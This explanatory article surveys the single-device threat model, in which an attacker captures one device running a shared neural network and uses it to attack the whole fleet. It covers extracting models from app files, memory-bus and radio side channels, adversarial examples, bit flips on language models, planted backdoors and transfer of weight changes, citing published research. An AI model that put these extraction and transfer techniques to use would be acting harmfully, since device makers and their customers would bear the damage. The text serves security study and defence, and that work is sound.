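# Attacking a fleet of devices from one captured device: the single-device threat model for shared neural networks

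## The setting: one model on many devices, and an attacker who holds one of them

The single-device threat model describes an attacker who gets hold of one device, studies the neural network on it, and uses what they learn to attack other devices that run the same network. The literature has no settled name for this threat model, and the terms used include cross-node attacks, single-client attacks and device capture.

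A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from numbers, called weights, rather than from written rules. The weights start out more or less arbitrary, and training adjusts them until the network does its task well. Together with the architecture (the network's layers and how they connect), the weights determine what the network computes. Two devices with the same architecture and weights give the same answer to the same input, including the same wrong answers, apart from small differences in how their chips round numbers.

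Many networks now run on phones, cars and household equipment instead of in a data centre. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026), a review of 71 works, describes how this is usually done. A company trains the network elsewhere, perhaps on a large server, then compresses it to run quickly on a small processor. The device can then produce answers without contacting the cloud, which saves time and keeps private data local. But the company also gives a copy of its model to everyone who buys the product.

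### One detector in 100,000 homes

Suppose a camera maker trains a detector to recognise people at a front door and ships it to 100,000 homes. Every camera holds a copy of the same model file. Such a file contains the network's structure, its trained weights and a description of its inputs and outputs, often with extras such as a list of labels, as *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) explains for phones. The cameras form a fleet, a set of devices that run the same network or close variants of it. When the maker improves the detector, it sends the cameras an update, which strictly means a change to the weights.

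Real fleets can be less uniform than this. A camera might adjust its detector to its own street, or an older camera might carry a more heavily compressed version, so its weights would differ from the common ones. But giving every device the same weights takes less work, so it is the normal case. In *Mind Your Boundaries*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) consider an owner who packages one trained model into an app and gives every user the same program with the same weights. They take it as obvious that a vendor cannot retrain a model for every download.

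In 2021, intruders gained access to 150,000 live cameras used by customers of Verkada, a company that ran AI on the cameras themselves. Oesch, Weber and colleagues (2026) attribute the breach to poor passwords, unencrypted customer data and weak network controls in *Toward Secure AI at the Edge*, a paper from Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Their account doesn't suggest that the intruders needed to know anything about a neural network. The single-device threat model describes another way to attack a fleet, in addition to ordinary security failures like these.

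### The attacker's goal, knowledge and abilities

A threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows and can do. Calling a camera secure is unclear without one, because a camera that withstands a burglar with a sticker may still fail against an engineer with a laboratory. The US standards agency NIST (2025) classifies attacks on machine learning by the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and by the stage at which the attacks happen.

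The single-device attacker wants to make the other devices misbehave and uses the captured one only to prepare. In the camera example, they may want every detector to overlook a person who wears a certain pattern, which NIST would class as an integrity violation. Or they may want the detectors to stop working, which is an availability breakdown. Someone who copies the model only to sell it has a different goal, even though the theft may look the same.

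The attacker has white-box access to one copy of the model. In this literature, that usually means knowing the architecture and the weights, while a black-box attacker sees only the outputs. NIST's definition requires full knowledge of the system, including the training data, so NIST would call an attacker who has the weights but not the data a gray-box attacker. This difference matters when comparing papers. An attacker can get the weights from a captured camera, but the camera does not normally contain the pictures used to train the model, and it has no record of how another camera may have changed since it left the factory.

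The attacker can do nearly anything to the device they hold, but no more to the other devices than any stranger could, unless they find another way in.

Zhang and colleagues give a formula for the case where the attacker crafts an input. M is the captured model and M′ is the model on some other device. The attacker takes an ordinary input x and searches for a small alteration δ, no larger than a fixed limit ε, that minimizes the loss L(M(x + δ), y). Here y is the wrong answer the attacker wants, and the loss measures how far the model is from giving it. The attack succeeds if M′(x + δ) = y, but the attacker cannot query M′ during the search. Any input that fools M also fools M′ if the two are exact copies; otherwise, success depends on how much they differ.

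Broken into stages, an attack on the camera fleet runs as follows:

1. Read the model. The attacker obtains the detector from one camera.
2. Craft a change. They work out, on their own copy, an altered input or altered weights that would make the detector fail.
3. Deliver it. They bring that change to the other cameras.
4. Have it work there. The change must have its effect on models that the attacker has not examined. Success on one model of an attack built on another is called transfer.

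Delivery is easy to overlook, because a person who has read a model seems to have it in their power. They have one copy of it in their power. A neighbour's camera should accept new weights only if they carry the maker's digital signature, a mark that only the holder of a secret key can produce, and a complete list of the detector's weights does not help anyone to produce that mark. **Reading one device does not give the power to write to another.**

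Research on bit flips, faults that change single binary digits of a model's weights in memory, assumes these two powers separately. *TFL* (2026), which makes language models give false answers to chosen questions with typically fewer than 50 flipped bits, assumes white-box access to the model and, separately, access to the same machine as the victim. *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs* (2026) is closer to the fleet case. Its attacker chooses a bit by studying one language model, then flips the corresponding bit in a vision-language model (a model that also handles images) built on top of it, without having seen the second model's weights. The paper assumes the attacker can make this flip. It transfers the bit's position within the network, not its address in physical memory, so its results help show whether a change works on another model but not how an attacker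 would make it there.

### Where the idea comes from

The reasoning is older than neural networks on devices. In *Security Pitfalls in Cryptography*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier (1998) wrote that in a good design, a hacker who takes apart one smart card should learn that card's secrets but nothing that helps to break the others. He later popularised the term "class break" for what happens when a design fails at this. In *Class Breaks*, Schneier (2016) uses the term to mean a flaw that breaks a whole class of systems at once. Mechanical locks have to be picked one at a time, but a flaw in the design of an electronic hotel lock may let one person make a card that opens every lock of that design. He compares this to the difference, for an insurer, between house fires and a flood that hits many houses at once.

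An attack on ordinary firmware, the software built into a device, illustrates this setting. In *A TOCTOU Attack on DICE Attestation*, Hristozov, Wettermann and Huber (2022) studied DICE, a standard that small connected devices use for attestation, which means giving a server evidence of which firmware they are running. They showed that malicious software could persist on a device and still pass this check. Their attacker buys or captures one device, copies its firmware, and develops and tests the attack on that device. The attacker then runs the attack remotely against every device with the same firmware. They state explicitly that the aim is to infect the fleet, not the captured device.

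They also state that the firmware must contain a programming error that lets an outsider take control. In their demonstration, which they ran over a wireless network against a common Bluetooth chip, they had put the error there themselves. The captured device gives the attacker knowledge of the target, but the attacker gets in through the error, and that knowledge would be much less useful against a fleet without one.

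An attack on a neural network may not need such an error. A door camera is designed to take in whatever appears in front of it, so an attacker can deliver a crafted input by showing it to the camera. Among the works discussed here, the earliest to state the idea clearly for neural networks is *Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices by Hearing Architectural Hints* (2019), which uses this route. In it, Hu, Liang and colleagues assume that the attacker has physical access to one edge device (a device that runs the network locally) and then attacks all the others that share its network. They call this "Hack-one, Attack-All-Others".

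Hu and colleagues craft adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a model gets them wrong. Their attack does not send new weights to any device. The attacker snoops on the traffic between the device's chips to recover the model's architecture, but not its weights, then trains substitute models with that architecture and builds the adversarial examples on them. Hu and colleagues tested this on ResNet18, a standard image classifier, with 100 pictures from each of ten classes and a chosen wrong answer. The attack success rate, meaning the share of attempts that produced the chosen answer, was 75.9 percent. It was between 14.6 and 25.5 percent with substitutes from unrelated families of networks, and 43 percent with substitutes from ResNet18's own family but without the recovered architecture.

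These figures show how much it helps an attacker to know the architecture. They are weaker evidence about fleets, because the experiment had one victim network and no second device, and it used a profiling program instead of physical snooping. However, an attacker who also had the weights would have an advantage over this one, since they could test attacks on an exact copy instead of an approximation.

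Two papers by largely the same group, *Mind Your Boundaries* and *Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), introduced the name "cross-node attack" in October 2026. The second paper objects that most robustness tests check only whether an adversarial example fools the device it was aimed at, and ignore the identical devices elsewhere. It calls the attack white-box in some places and black-box in others, which is a little confusing, but both labels fit because the attacker has full knowledge of the model from the captured copy and cannot see inside the particular device they go on to attack.

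### How much access the attacker has

Attackers who hold a device range from a customer with a phone to a team with a microscope. Oesch and colleagues divide them into four profiles.

| Profile | What the attacker can do | In the camera example |
|---|---|---|
| A1, input and query access | Choose inputs and observe the outputs that the device gives by design | Walk past the camera and see whether it raises an alert |
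| A2, software control | Control an application, operating system or driver outside the protected part of the device | Run their own program on the camera |
| A3, device capture | Read storage, use debugging connections, measure power use or radio emissions, cause limited faults | Buy a camera and open it on a workbench |
| A4, laboratory access | Also take apart the chip's packaging and probe the circuits inside | Send the chip to a specialist laboratory |

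The order is rough because software alone can trigger some physical faults, and holding the device does not automatically give an attacker control of the protected part of its processor. Oesch and colleagues also want any security claim to state the attacker's budget, meaning the number of queries or measurements, the time and equipment, and the number of captured devices. The single-device attacker has one captured device. A multi-device attacker, who reads or controls several and combines the information from them, needs a separate analysis.

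The profiles are most useful for fleets if one applies them to each device separately, though the paper does not state this explicitly. Someone who opens a camera on a workbench is an A3 attacker against that camera. The same person is at best an A1 attacker against the camera across the street, and may not be an attacker at all against one in another country until they find a way to reach it.

Oesch and colleagues want designers to replace a general notion of "secure" with three questions: how much one captured device reveals, what the attacker can then do to the rest of the fleet, and how the defenders would detect and repair tampering. They write that if every device runs the same model, "one extraction compromises them all", because an adversarial example built on the stolen copy works everywhere. They offer this as an argument and ran no experiment on it. The claim is almost certainly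 true for exact copies that receive exactly the same input, but it needs testing when the inputs differ, as when 100,000 cameras see a printed pattern at different angles and in different light.

Their main scenario also assumes that the model's owner and the release process are trustworthy, and treats the theft of signing keys and tampering in the supply chain as separate cases. This separation is right, because anyone who held the camera maker's signing key could send any weights to all the cameras and would have little need to capture one first.

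### What the attacker crafts

Papers on this subject use the word "attack" for things that differ a good deal in what they change and in what is needed to deliver them. Of these, only adversarial examples leave the model's weights unchanged.

| Crafted change | What becomes different on the attacked device | What delivery requires |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement file | All the weights | The device must accept and load a new model |
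| Added difference | The weights that the difference touches | The device must apply the difference to its present weights |
| Adapter | A small set of extra weights beside the originals | The device must load the addition together with the model |
| Flipped bits | A few binary digits of the weights | Something must disturb the device's memory or storage |
| Training contribution | The next version of the shared model | A server must accept the contribution and combine it with others |
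| Adversarial example | Only the input | The input must reach the device's sensor or data feed |

In federated learning, devices send weight changes to a server, which combines them into one model for all the devices. An attacker who holds one device can contribute to training by sending weight changes from it. NIST classifies this as a form of model control, the power to set a model's weights. It places adversarial examples under control of the data that a finished model receives.

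The main obstacle differs between rows. A replacement file overwrites the old weights, so it hardly matters whether they matched the captured copy, and the attacker's main problem is getting the device to accept the file. An added difference or a flipped bit needs similar access, and its effect also depends on the existing weights, which may not be the ones the attacker studied. Delivering an adversarial example may be as simple as holding up a picture, but the example may not work on the other device. Tsiatsikas and colleagues found that adversarial attacks make up roughly a third of the attack literature in their review, but that none of the defence papers in it addressed them.

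An example from Huang and colleagues shows how easy it is to overlook the step of getting an altered model onto other people's devices. An attacker extracts the model from a traffic-sign app, alters it, puts it back into the app, and later triggers the hidden behaviour by placing a specially made mark on a real sign. All of this can work on the attacker's own phone, but it endangers another driver only if that driver's phone is running the altered app.

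The hidden behaviour in that example is a backdoor, meaning that the model works normally until a chosen trigger appears in the input. People sometimes confuse backdoors with adversarial examples, since in both cases something odd in the picture produces a wrong answer. Wingarz, Lauscher and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, a survey of AI on edge devices, distinguish the two by whether anyone has tampered with the model. An adversarial example exploits weak spots that training left by accident, whereas a backdoor is a weak spot that somebody put there. An attacker can plant a backdoor by any of the routes in the table that alter weights. To use one against the camera fleet, they would have to get the changed weights onto the cameras, and then somebody would have to carry the trigger to the door.

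## Reading the model out of one device

An attacker who owns one of the door cameras still has to extract the detector from it. The detector's weights are stored in a file on the camera. Whenever the camera analyses a picture, the weights move from a memory chip to the processor, and the processor's arithmetic slightly changes its power use and the radio waves it gives off. An attacker can try to read the model at any of these points, but some reveal far more than others.

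### Model files in apps and system storage

The easiest way to get the model is to copy its file, which, if unencrypted, gives the attacker the architecture and all the weights. If the model is inside a phone app, the attacker needs only the app package, which anyone can download from the app store. Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models*, searched 173,905 Android apps and extracted 244 models in TensorFlow Lite, a common format for neural networks on phones.

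A copied model file used to be of limited use to an attacker. Attackers need gradients to craft adversarial examples efficiently, because gradients give the direction and amount by which a small change to each pixel would change the loss. Software for running networks on phones usually doesn't compute gradients, because a finished product doesn't need them, and some people saw this as a form of protection. Attackers got around it by finding a similar model on the web and crafting their examples on that.

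Zhou and colleagues wrote a program, REOM, that converts a phone model back into a format with gradients. Existing tools could convert 16 of the 244 models, while REOM converted 92.6 percent. Attacks built on lookalike models succeeded 10.23 percent of the time. Using the converted models raised the rate to 89.03 percent, even though the alterations to the input were a hundred times smaller. The difference shows how much an attacker gains from having the real weights instead of a good guess at them. It doesn't measure transfer between devices, because the attacked models were the ones REOM had converted.

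An attacker can also read some models that are built into the operating system rather than shipped in an app. In *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026) collected 1,137 model files and bundles from software for iPhones, iPads, Macs and Apple TVs, and found that 368 of them exposed learned numbers without encryption. They call this a lower bound, because they sampled only a small part of each weight file. But the count may also be too high, because their test accepted samples in which every number was the same. Of the 281 weight files that passed, 43 passed only on such samples, and those 43 held about half of the data.

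Reading these models takes surprisingly little privilege:

- **No device at all.** 644 of the 1,137 items came from system images that anyone can download.
- **An ordinary app.** Apps run in a sandbox, which limits the files they can open. Agyemang and colleagues infer that an app could still load some system models, but they ran their tests outside the sandbox.
- **Root access.** A program with full administrative rights can read every model file on an otherwise normal device. Apple seals the system files against changes, which matters for rewriting a model but does nothing to stop someone reading it.

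So for many of these models, an attacker could download the software instead of capturing a device. An attacker could do the same with the door cameras if their maker put unencrypted firmware on its website. A model copied from one product may also be used in others. All 22 models in one of Apple's formats on the iPad were identical to those on the iPhone. Of the 100 compiled models on the Apple TV, 84 matched a copy in Apple's other system software, 51 of them byte for byte and the other 33 in their descriptive data.

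An attacker who can read every weight of a network still can't be sure what input reaches it if the files leave out the component that prepares that input. Apple's filter for text messages in US English takes in text that another component has already turned into numbers, and Agyemang and colleagues could not find that component in any of the files. When they used a stand-in they had built, invisible characters changed the filter's answer on 14 of 20 messages, which they treat as an approximate upper limit for the real filter.

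Encrypting the file protects the model in storage, but the device must decrypt the weights to use them, so a determined attacker can look for them after decryption.

### Weights on the memory bus

The memory bus is the set of wires between the processor and its memory chips. Most networks are too large to fit inside the processor, so the device fetches the weights over these wires every time it runs the network. Watching this traffic without permission is a form of snooping. (Snooping on the training updates that other devices send is a different matter, because it needs access to more than the captured device.)

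In *SEALing Neural Network Models in Secure Deep Learning Accelerators*, Zuo, Hua and colleagues (2020) assume that an attacker can probe the bus between the processor and memory chips and read the data passing along it. They treat the chips as secure, but all the weights have to cross the bus, so the attacker learns as much as from an unencrypted model file. Zuo and colleagues assume the attack works and test only the defence.

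That defence is to encrypt everything that crosses the bus. It works well for ordinary processors but badly for graphics processors (GPUs), which run many neural networks. In a simulated GPU, Zuo and colleagues found that standard memory encryption cut the number of instructions completed per clock cycle by 45 to 54 percent on matrix multiplication, the main operation in a neural network. A GPU's bus carries at least 160 gigabytes a second, while an encryption unit handles about 8. Their simulated GPU had six units, which together handle 48, and they judged that more would take up too much of the chip.

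Their design, SEAL, reduces the slowdown by leaving the least important weights unencrypted and by storing the counters that the encryption needs next to the data, which avoids extra memory accesses. This cuts the performance loss to between 5 and 7 percent compared with no encryption. Zuo and colleagues chose how much to encrypt by testing how far the exposed weights helped someone copy the model or craft adversarial examples. The safety of that choice therefore depends on those tests, and an attacker with a better method might learn more from the same weights.

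### What addresses reveal when the data are encrypted

Ordinary memory encryption hides the data on the bus but leaves readable the addresses that the processor sends to the memory chip to fetch it. Hu and colleagues use these addresses in their "Hack-one, Attack-All-Others" attack. Several of them also worked on SEAL, but here they assume a much weaker attacker, who sees where and when the processor reads and writes but none of the data.

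A second set of wires, the PCIe bus, connects the GPU to the main processor. The attacker learns from this bus when each small program on the GPU starts and stops and how much data goes in and out. A single layer of the network may need more than ten of these programs, so the traffic is not neatly divided into layers. Hu and colleagues reconstruct the architecture in three steps.

1. **Identify the layers.** Different kinds of layer take different amounts of time and move different amounts of data. These differences are not enough on their own, and about 30 percent of identifications were wrong when Hu and colleagues looked at each program separately. But layers also tend to follow one another in certain orders, much as words do in a sentence. They therefore used a method from speech recognition to find the most likely sequence. They generated 8,500 random networks, trained the method on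 80 percent of them and kept the rest for checking it.
2. **Find the connections.** While a finished network runs, its weights stay fixed, and only the intermediate results get written to memory and read back. If one layer writes to an address and a later layer reads from it, the first must feed the second.
3. **Work out the sizes.** Some layers read almost all their input over the bus, so the amount of traffic gives the size of that input. The output of one layer is the input of the next, which lets the attacker work out the sizes of the neighbouring layers too.

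The third step can leave more than one answer. A convolutional layer, the usual kind in image recognition, slides a small grid of weights over a picture. Its output height is

⌊(H + 2P − K) / S⌋ + 1,

where H is the input height, P the padding added at each edge, K the height of the grid and S the number of pixels it moves at a time. The brackets mean rounding down. With an input height of 224 and S = 2, a grid of height 7 with padding 3 gives an output height of 112, but so does a grid of height 3 with padding 1. Hu and colleagues settle such cases by assuming common values for K and S.

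They measured the error in the layer sequence as the number of layer insertions, deletions or replacements needed to correct it, divided by the true number of layers. This error averaged about 0.08 on random networks held out of training. It was 0.04 for ResNet34, a deeper relative of ResNet18, and 0.132 for NASNet, a large network with more complex connections.

None of this reveals the weights. Suppose two companies use the same architecture, but one trains it to recognise people and the other to recognise parcels. On ordinary hardware, both networks fetch the same number of weights from the same places in the same order and multiply them in the same way, so the addresses would look alike.

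The attacker uses substitute models with the recovered architecture and searches for an input alteration that fools several of them at once. The substitutes' weights differ from the device's, but networks of similar design often make similar mistakes, so an alteration that fools several substitutes has a better chance of fooling the device too. Hu and colleagues used groups of four substitutes. Their attacker also needs to feed inputs to the captured device and see its answers, so the full attack requires more than listening to the bus.

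Attacks built with the recovered network succeeded 75.9 percent of the time, compared with at most 25.5 percent for those built with unrelated architectures, even though the recovered network was missing one layer and had one extra. In a closer test on a single pair of classes, groups of four substitutes picked at random from standard networks succeeded 17 percent of the time on average and 34 percent at best. Every random group that did better than 20 percent included a network from the victim's family. An attacker may therefore get part of the benefit by guessing the right family, which a maker might reveal in a data sheet.

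There are two reasons to expect an attack to achieve less in practice. First, the experiment used a profiling program instead of a physical probe, and ran it on an Nvidia K40, a GPU for servers and workstations. It therefore shows what the traffic would reveal but not how easily someone could record it from a camera. Second, the test pictures came from ImageNet, a large public collection, while a camera maker's training pictures are usually private. An attacker would have to gather similar pictures or label their own with the captured camera's outputs, and either substitute would probably be worse.

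Oblivious RAM hides which addresses the processor is using, but Hu and colleagues say it can increase memory traffic up to tenfold, which they consider impractical for a GPU. Adding random traffic has less overhead but gives little protection. When they changed the measured amounts of traffic by 30 percent at random, the error in the layer sequence rose only from 0.08 to 0.16. They suggest that fake write-then-read patterns might protect more by disrupting the step that finds connections, but they did not test this.

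### Power use and radio emissions

Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023), in *BarraCUDA*, begin roughly where Hu and colleagues stop. They assume the attacker already knows the architecture, perhaps from an earlier attack, and try to recover the weights from the radio waves the chip gives off. They attacked two Nvidia Jetson boards, which are small GPU computers that companies build into products such as cameras and robots.

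The attack works because a chip cannot compute a long sum in one go. A layer multiplies each input x by a weight w and adds up the results, which gives a series of partial sums:

s_j = s_(j−1) + w_j · x_j.

An attacker who knows the inputs and has already recovered the weights before w_j can calculate what s_j would be for each plausible value of w_j. When the chip replaces s_(j−1) with s_j, some bits flip, and the number of flips affects the strength of the signal. The attacker runs the network on many inputs and keeps the candidate whose predicted flips best match the measurements. A 16-bit weight between −5 and 5 has about 35,000 candidates.

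This takes much more access than copying a file. The attacker opens the device, removes the metal block that cools the chip, and holds a probe near certain components. Horvath and colleagues also learned where and when the signal leaks by using a second board of the same type, on which they could set the weights. The second board can be bought blank from a shop, so this is still a single-device attack in the sense that only one device holds the secret model.

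| | Jetson Nano | Jetson Orin Nano |
|---|---|---|
| Format of the weights | 16-bit floating point | 8-bit integers |
| Time to collect measurements | 10 days | 1 day |
| Time to align them | 1 to 2 days | 1 day |
| Time to recover one weight | 6 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Numbers recovered | 9,564, from two layers | 316, from one layer |

The attacked network, EfficientNet-B0, has millions of weights. Extracting a million weights at six minutes each would take one machine more than eleven years, but many machines can share the work. Horvath and colleagues could not afford to extract a whole model, but they think a well-funded company or state could. An attacker targeting a fleet would have to extract the model only once.

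Nvidia acknowledged the findings and recommended that users prevent physical access to the boards. That advice is little help to a company that sells its cameras to the public, since the attacker may be a customer. Better shielding would weaken the signal. The software could also shuffle the order of the multiplications or mix random numbers into them, so that the attacker no longer knows what to predict, but this would slow the network down.

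It is doubtful that money and patience are enough. Three of the BarraCUDA researchers later co-wrote *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026), which questions how far such attacks can go. The paper points out that researchers borrowed these methods from attacks on encryption and had shown them only on toy networks or on the first one or two layers of larger ones. Qaiss and colleagues know of no attack that has recovered every layer of a realistic trained network from an edge device.

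To see whether the trouble lies only in the measuring, Qaiss and colleagues simulated an attacker with perfect, noise-free measurements. They counted the traces needed, where a trace is the record of one run. Recovering the key of AES, a standard encryption method, takes fewer than ten. For the neural networks, they asked only for a copy as accurate as the original:

| Target | Layers | Weights | Noise-free traces needed |
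|---|---|---|---|
| Small image classifier | 8 | about 550,000 | 5,000 |
| VGG-11 | 11 | about 9.7 million | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | about 11 million | more than 200,000 |

VGG-11 and ResNet-18 have similar numbers of weights but gave very different results, which suggests that depth matters more than size. The attempt on ResNet-18 failed after more than $5,000 of computing. Recovering the exact weights is harder still, and 150,000 perfect traces were not enough even for the small classifier.

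One reason is rounding. Between 8 and 16, the 16-bit format can store only multiples of 0.0078125. If a partial sum is 8, adding either 0.002 or 0.003 leaves it at 8. Two weights that contribute these amounts produce the same number in the chip, so the attacker can't tell them apart at this step, however good the probe is. The attacker needs other inputs for which the results differ. Partial sums tend to grow as the chip adds more terms, which makes the problem worse for later weights.

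The other reason is that a classifier discards differences between inputs until only the answer is left, whereas encryption spreads small differences everywhere. Many inputs look much the same deep in the network, which gives the attacker less variety to work with. Real photographs helped more than random noise because they kept the deeper layers more varied. Qaiss and colleagues also criticise the practice of testing on networks with random weights, as in BarraCUDA. In their simulation, numbers inside such a network either grew too large for the format or shrank towards zero, and the attack failed in the deeper layers, while in a trained network the attack got much further.

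With realistic noise, the first layer alone needed more than ten million traces. This is consistent with BarraCUDA, which used up to 20 million for its 16-bit weights. The two papers differ, if at all, on what an attacker with more resources could achieve, and the newer results make simply scaling up the attack look much less promising.

An attacker who wants to fool the other cameras may not need exact weights. Qaiss and colleagues found that their approximate copies were good enough to craft adversarial examples, because many small errors disappear as data pass through the network.

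### Holding only the first layers

Physical attacks tend to recover only the first layers of a network. Qaiss and colleagues tested whether a partial recovery is still useful. They kept the layers they had recovered correctly, replaced the rest with new ones, and trained the result on labelled images. The more layers they had recovered, the fewer images they needed to match the original's accuracy, and the more often adversarial examples built on the copy also fooled the original.

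Some products by design store only the first layers of the network on the device, which runs them and sends the intermediate results to a server that runs the rest. An attacker who captures such a device cannot find the later layers on it, whatever equipment they have. *Edge-Only Universal Adversarial Attacks in Distributed Learning* (Rossolini, Baldi and colleagues, 2024) examines what this attacker can still do.

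They made a universal alteration, a single pattern that can be added to any picture. This suits an attack on a fleet because the attacker seldom knows what will be in front of another camera. They took 50 pictures of a chosen class and 1,000 of other things, and trained small classifiers to tell the two groups apart from the outputs of the layers they held. They then adjusted the pattern until those layers responded to ordinary pictures with the pattern added as if they showed the chosen class, and no step used the server's part of the network.

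One test on 5,000 ImageNet pictures compared an attacker who held the first quarter of the network's main body with one who held all of it. Both networks below classify more than 70 percent of unaltered pictures correctly, so lower accuracy under attack means a stronger attack.

| Network | Accuracy under attack, first quarter known | Accuracy under attack, whole main body known |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 12.25% | 10.25% |
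| ResNet50 | 33.13% | 22.42% |

Hiding three quarters of the main body made hardly any difference for MobileNetV2, a network designed for phones. It helped more with ResNet50, but the attack still made two thirds of its answers wrong.

The attacker had much less control over which wrong answer the model gave. Patterns built on the early layers almost never produced the chosen class, because the later layers transformed the results in ways the attacker could not predict. Rossolini and colleagues treat forcing a chosen error as a separate problem from causing errors in general. This limited control would protect a system that distinguishes a thousand kinds of object. It might do little for a door camera that decides only whether a person is there, since any error on a picture of a person is the one the attacker wants.

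### What each kind of access supports

| What the attacker can observe | Access needed | What they learn | What gets in the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored model file | An app package, a published system image, or sufficient rights on the device | Architecture and all weights; gradients after conversion | Encryption of the file; missing components around the model |
| Data on the memory bus | A probe inside the device | Architecture and all weights | Memory encryption |
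| Addresses and timing only | Probes on the memory bus and the PCIe bus | A close approximation of the architecture, but no weights | Hiding the pattern of memory use, at a high cost in speed |
| Radio emissions or power use | An opened device, known inputs and a known architecture | Some weights, so far from the first layers | Shielding, shuffled or masked arithmetic, noise and the depth of the network |
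| First layers of a split network | Any route that reads the device's part of the model | The early weights, which can be enough to cause errors but rarely a chosen one | Keeping more of the network on the server |

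## Why a change built on one copy works on the others

An attacker who has copied the door camera's detector can test a change on the copy as often as they like, but not on the other 99,999 cameras. We start with changes to the weights and cover altered inputs later, because it is easiest to work out how well a weight change will work on the other cameras. We assume for now that the attacker has some way to deliver the change, which is a separate problem.

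### The common weights and the local difference

Write the weights of device i as

w_i = c + ℓ_i,

where c is the common weights that the maker shipped and ℓ_i is the local difference, the gap between this device's weights and the common ones. In a fleet of exact copies, every ℓ_i is zero. The attacker sees only w_1, the weights of the captured device, and usually can't tell how much of w_1 is common and how much is local.

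They choose an update u that makes the network misbehave when they add it to w_1. If they deliver the same update to device i, that device will run with the weights c + ℓ_i + u. In a fleet of N devices, the attacker's success is

(number of devices on which c + ℓ_i + u does what the attacker wants) / N.

This figure is a share of devices, whereas most papers report a share of attempts on a single model, such as the share of pictures it gets wrong. The difference matters to a burglar, because an update could make every camera fail to detect half of all visitors, or make half of the cameras fail to detect anyone.

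If all the devices have the same weights and process their inputs in the same way, a change that works on one works on all of them. A camera that crops its pictures differently is not an exact copy, even if it has the same weights. Differences in how chips round numbers will rarely matter unless the network was close to undecided.

A change also transfers automatically if the attacker replaces the whole file, because the new file overwrites all of c + ℓ_i, including the local difference ℓ_i. The file still has to be compatible with the device, and an older camera with a more heavily compressed detector might not be able to load it.

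Flipped bits can be much more sensitive to local differences. Suppose the cameras store each weight as a whole number between −128 and 127, and a certain weight is 63 on one camera and 64 on another. Flipping the binary digit that stands for 64 turns the 63 into 127 and the 64 into 0. The same flip pushes the two weights in opposite directions, whereas adding 10 to both would have left them one step apart.

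### A simple guarantee for near-copies

For an added difference, we can work out how close two devices must be for an attack to carry over. The reasoning below is an illustration, not a measured law.

Define the attack margin as the score that the network gives to the attacker's chosen answer minus the highest score it gives to any other answer. The attack works when the margin is above zero. Let s be the margin on device 1 after the update, and suppose that the margin changes by at most G for each unit of distance between two sets of weights. Both devices receive the same update, so it cancels out when one compares them:

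d = ‖(c + ℓ_i + u) − (c + ℓ_1 + u)‖ = ‖ℓ_i − ℓ_1‖.

The margin on device i is therefore at least

s − G·d.

If s = 2 and G = 4, the margin at a distance of 0.3 is at least 2 − 1.2 = 0.8, so the attack works. At a distance of 0.6, the worst-case margin is 2 − 2.4 = −0.4, so the attack may still work but isn't guaranteed to. The attack is guaranteed to work on every device closer than d = s/G, which is 0.5 here.

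The attacker would struggle to use this formula in practice. They don't know d, because they have seen only one device. They can estimate G around their own copy, but the estimate has to hold all the way to the other device's weights. For a network with millions of weights, the worst case is likely to be so bad that the formula guarantees very little. Most local differences will not point in the worst direction, however, so real attacks should often work on devices whose weights differ by much more than the formula allows.

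The formula is more useful for showing what each side can influence. The attacker can increase s by crafting a change that works by a wide margin. The maker can increase d or train the devices' models to react differently to the same change. The same inequality holds for an altered input, with s as the input's margin on the captured model.

### What it costs to see only one device

Suppose three devices differ in only one weight, which is 0.5 on the first, 0.4 on the second and 0.0 on the third. The attack works if this weight reaches 1.0. The attacker has captured the first device and must choose one amount to add to the weight on all three.

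| Amount added | Device 1 | Device 2 | Device 3 | Works on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1 of 3 |
| 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 2 of 3 |
| 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 3 of 3 |

On the captured device, adding 0.5 is enough. An attacker can't tell from that device that 0.6 would also work on the second, or that the third needs 1.0. In the formula, G is 1 here, and adding 0.6 gives a margin of 0.1 on the first device. That margin is just enough to cover the second device, which is at a distance of 0.1, but not the third, which is at 0.5.

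An attacker who doesn't know how much the other devices need can add more than the first device required. But adding 1.0, twice that amount, is more likely to disturb the rest of the network's behaviour. If the detector starts missing parcels as well as people, users will complain. An attacker who could read all three devices would know exactly how much to add. One who happened to capture the third device would have added 1.0 and, by luck, succeeded on all three.

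### Reusing weight differences between related models

Real networks have many weights, so experiments are needed to tell whether an added difference carries over. Most of the relevant experiments come from people who wanted to save money on training, not from attackers. When a company releases a new version of a model, everyone who fine-tuned the old version (trained it further for their own purpose) has to repeat the work. It would be cheaper to subtract the old model's weights from those of its fine-tuned version and add the difference to the new model's weights.

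The idea grew out of task arithmetic, a 2023 method that takes the difference between a model's weights before and after fine-tuning and adds it to the original model, subtracts it, or combines it with other differences. Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues (2025) note in *Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models* that researchers using this method usually assumed every difference came from the same starting model, meaning that ℓ_i was zero in the notation above.

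*Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer* (Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) dropped that assumption. It used Llama 3.0 and Llama 3.1, two versions of a language model that Meta publishes, each with 8 billion weights. Each version comes as a base model, trained only to continue text, and an "Instruct" model, which Meta trained further to follow instructions. Lin and colleagues subtracted the weights of the 3.0 base model from those of the 3.0 Instruct model and added the difference to the weights of the 3.1 base model, without any further training.

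| Model | Following instructions | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 base | 36.4 | 56.6 |
| Llama 3.1 base plus the difference from 3.0 | 83.3 | 79.8 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 80.5 | 86.5 |

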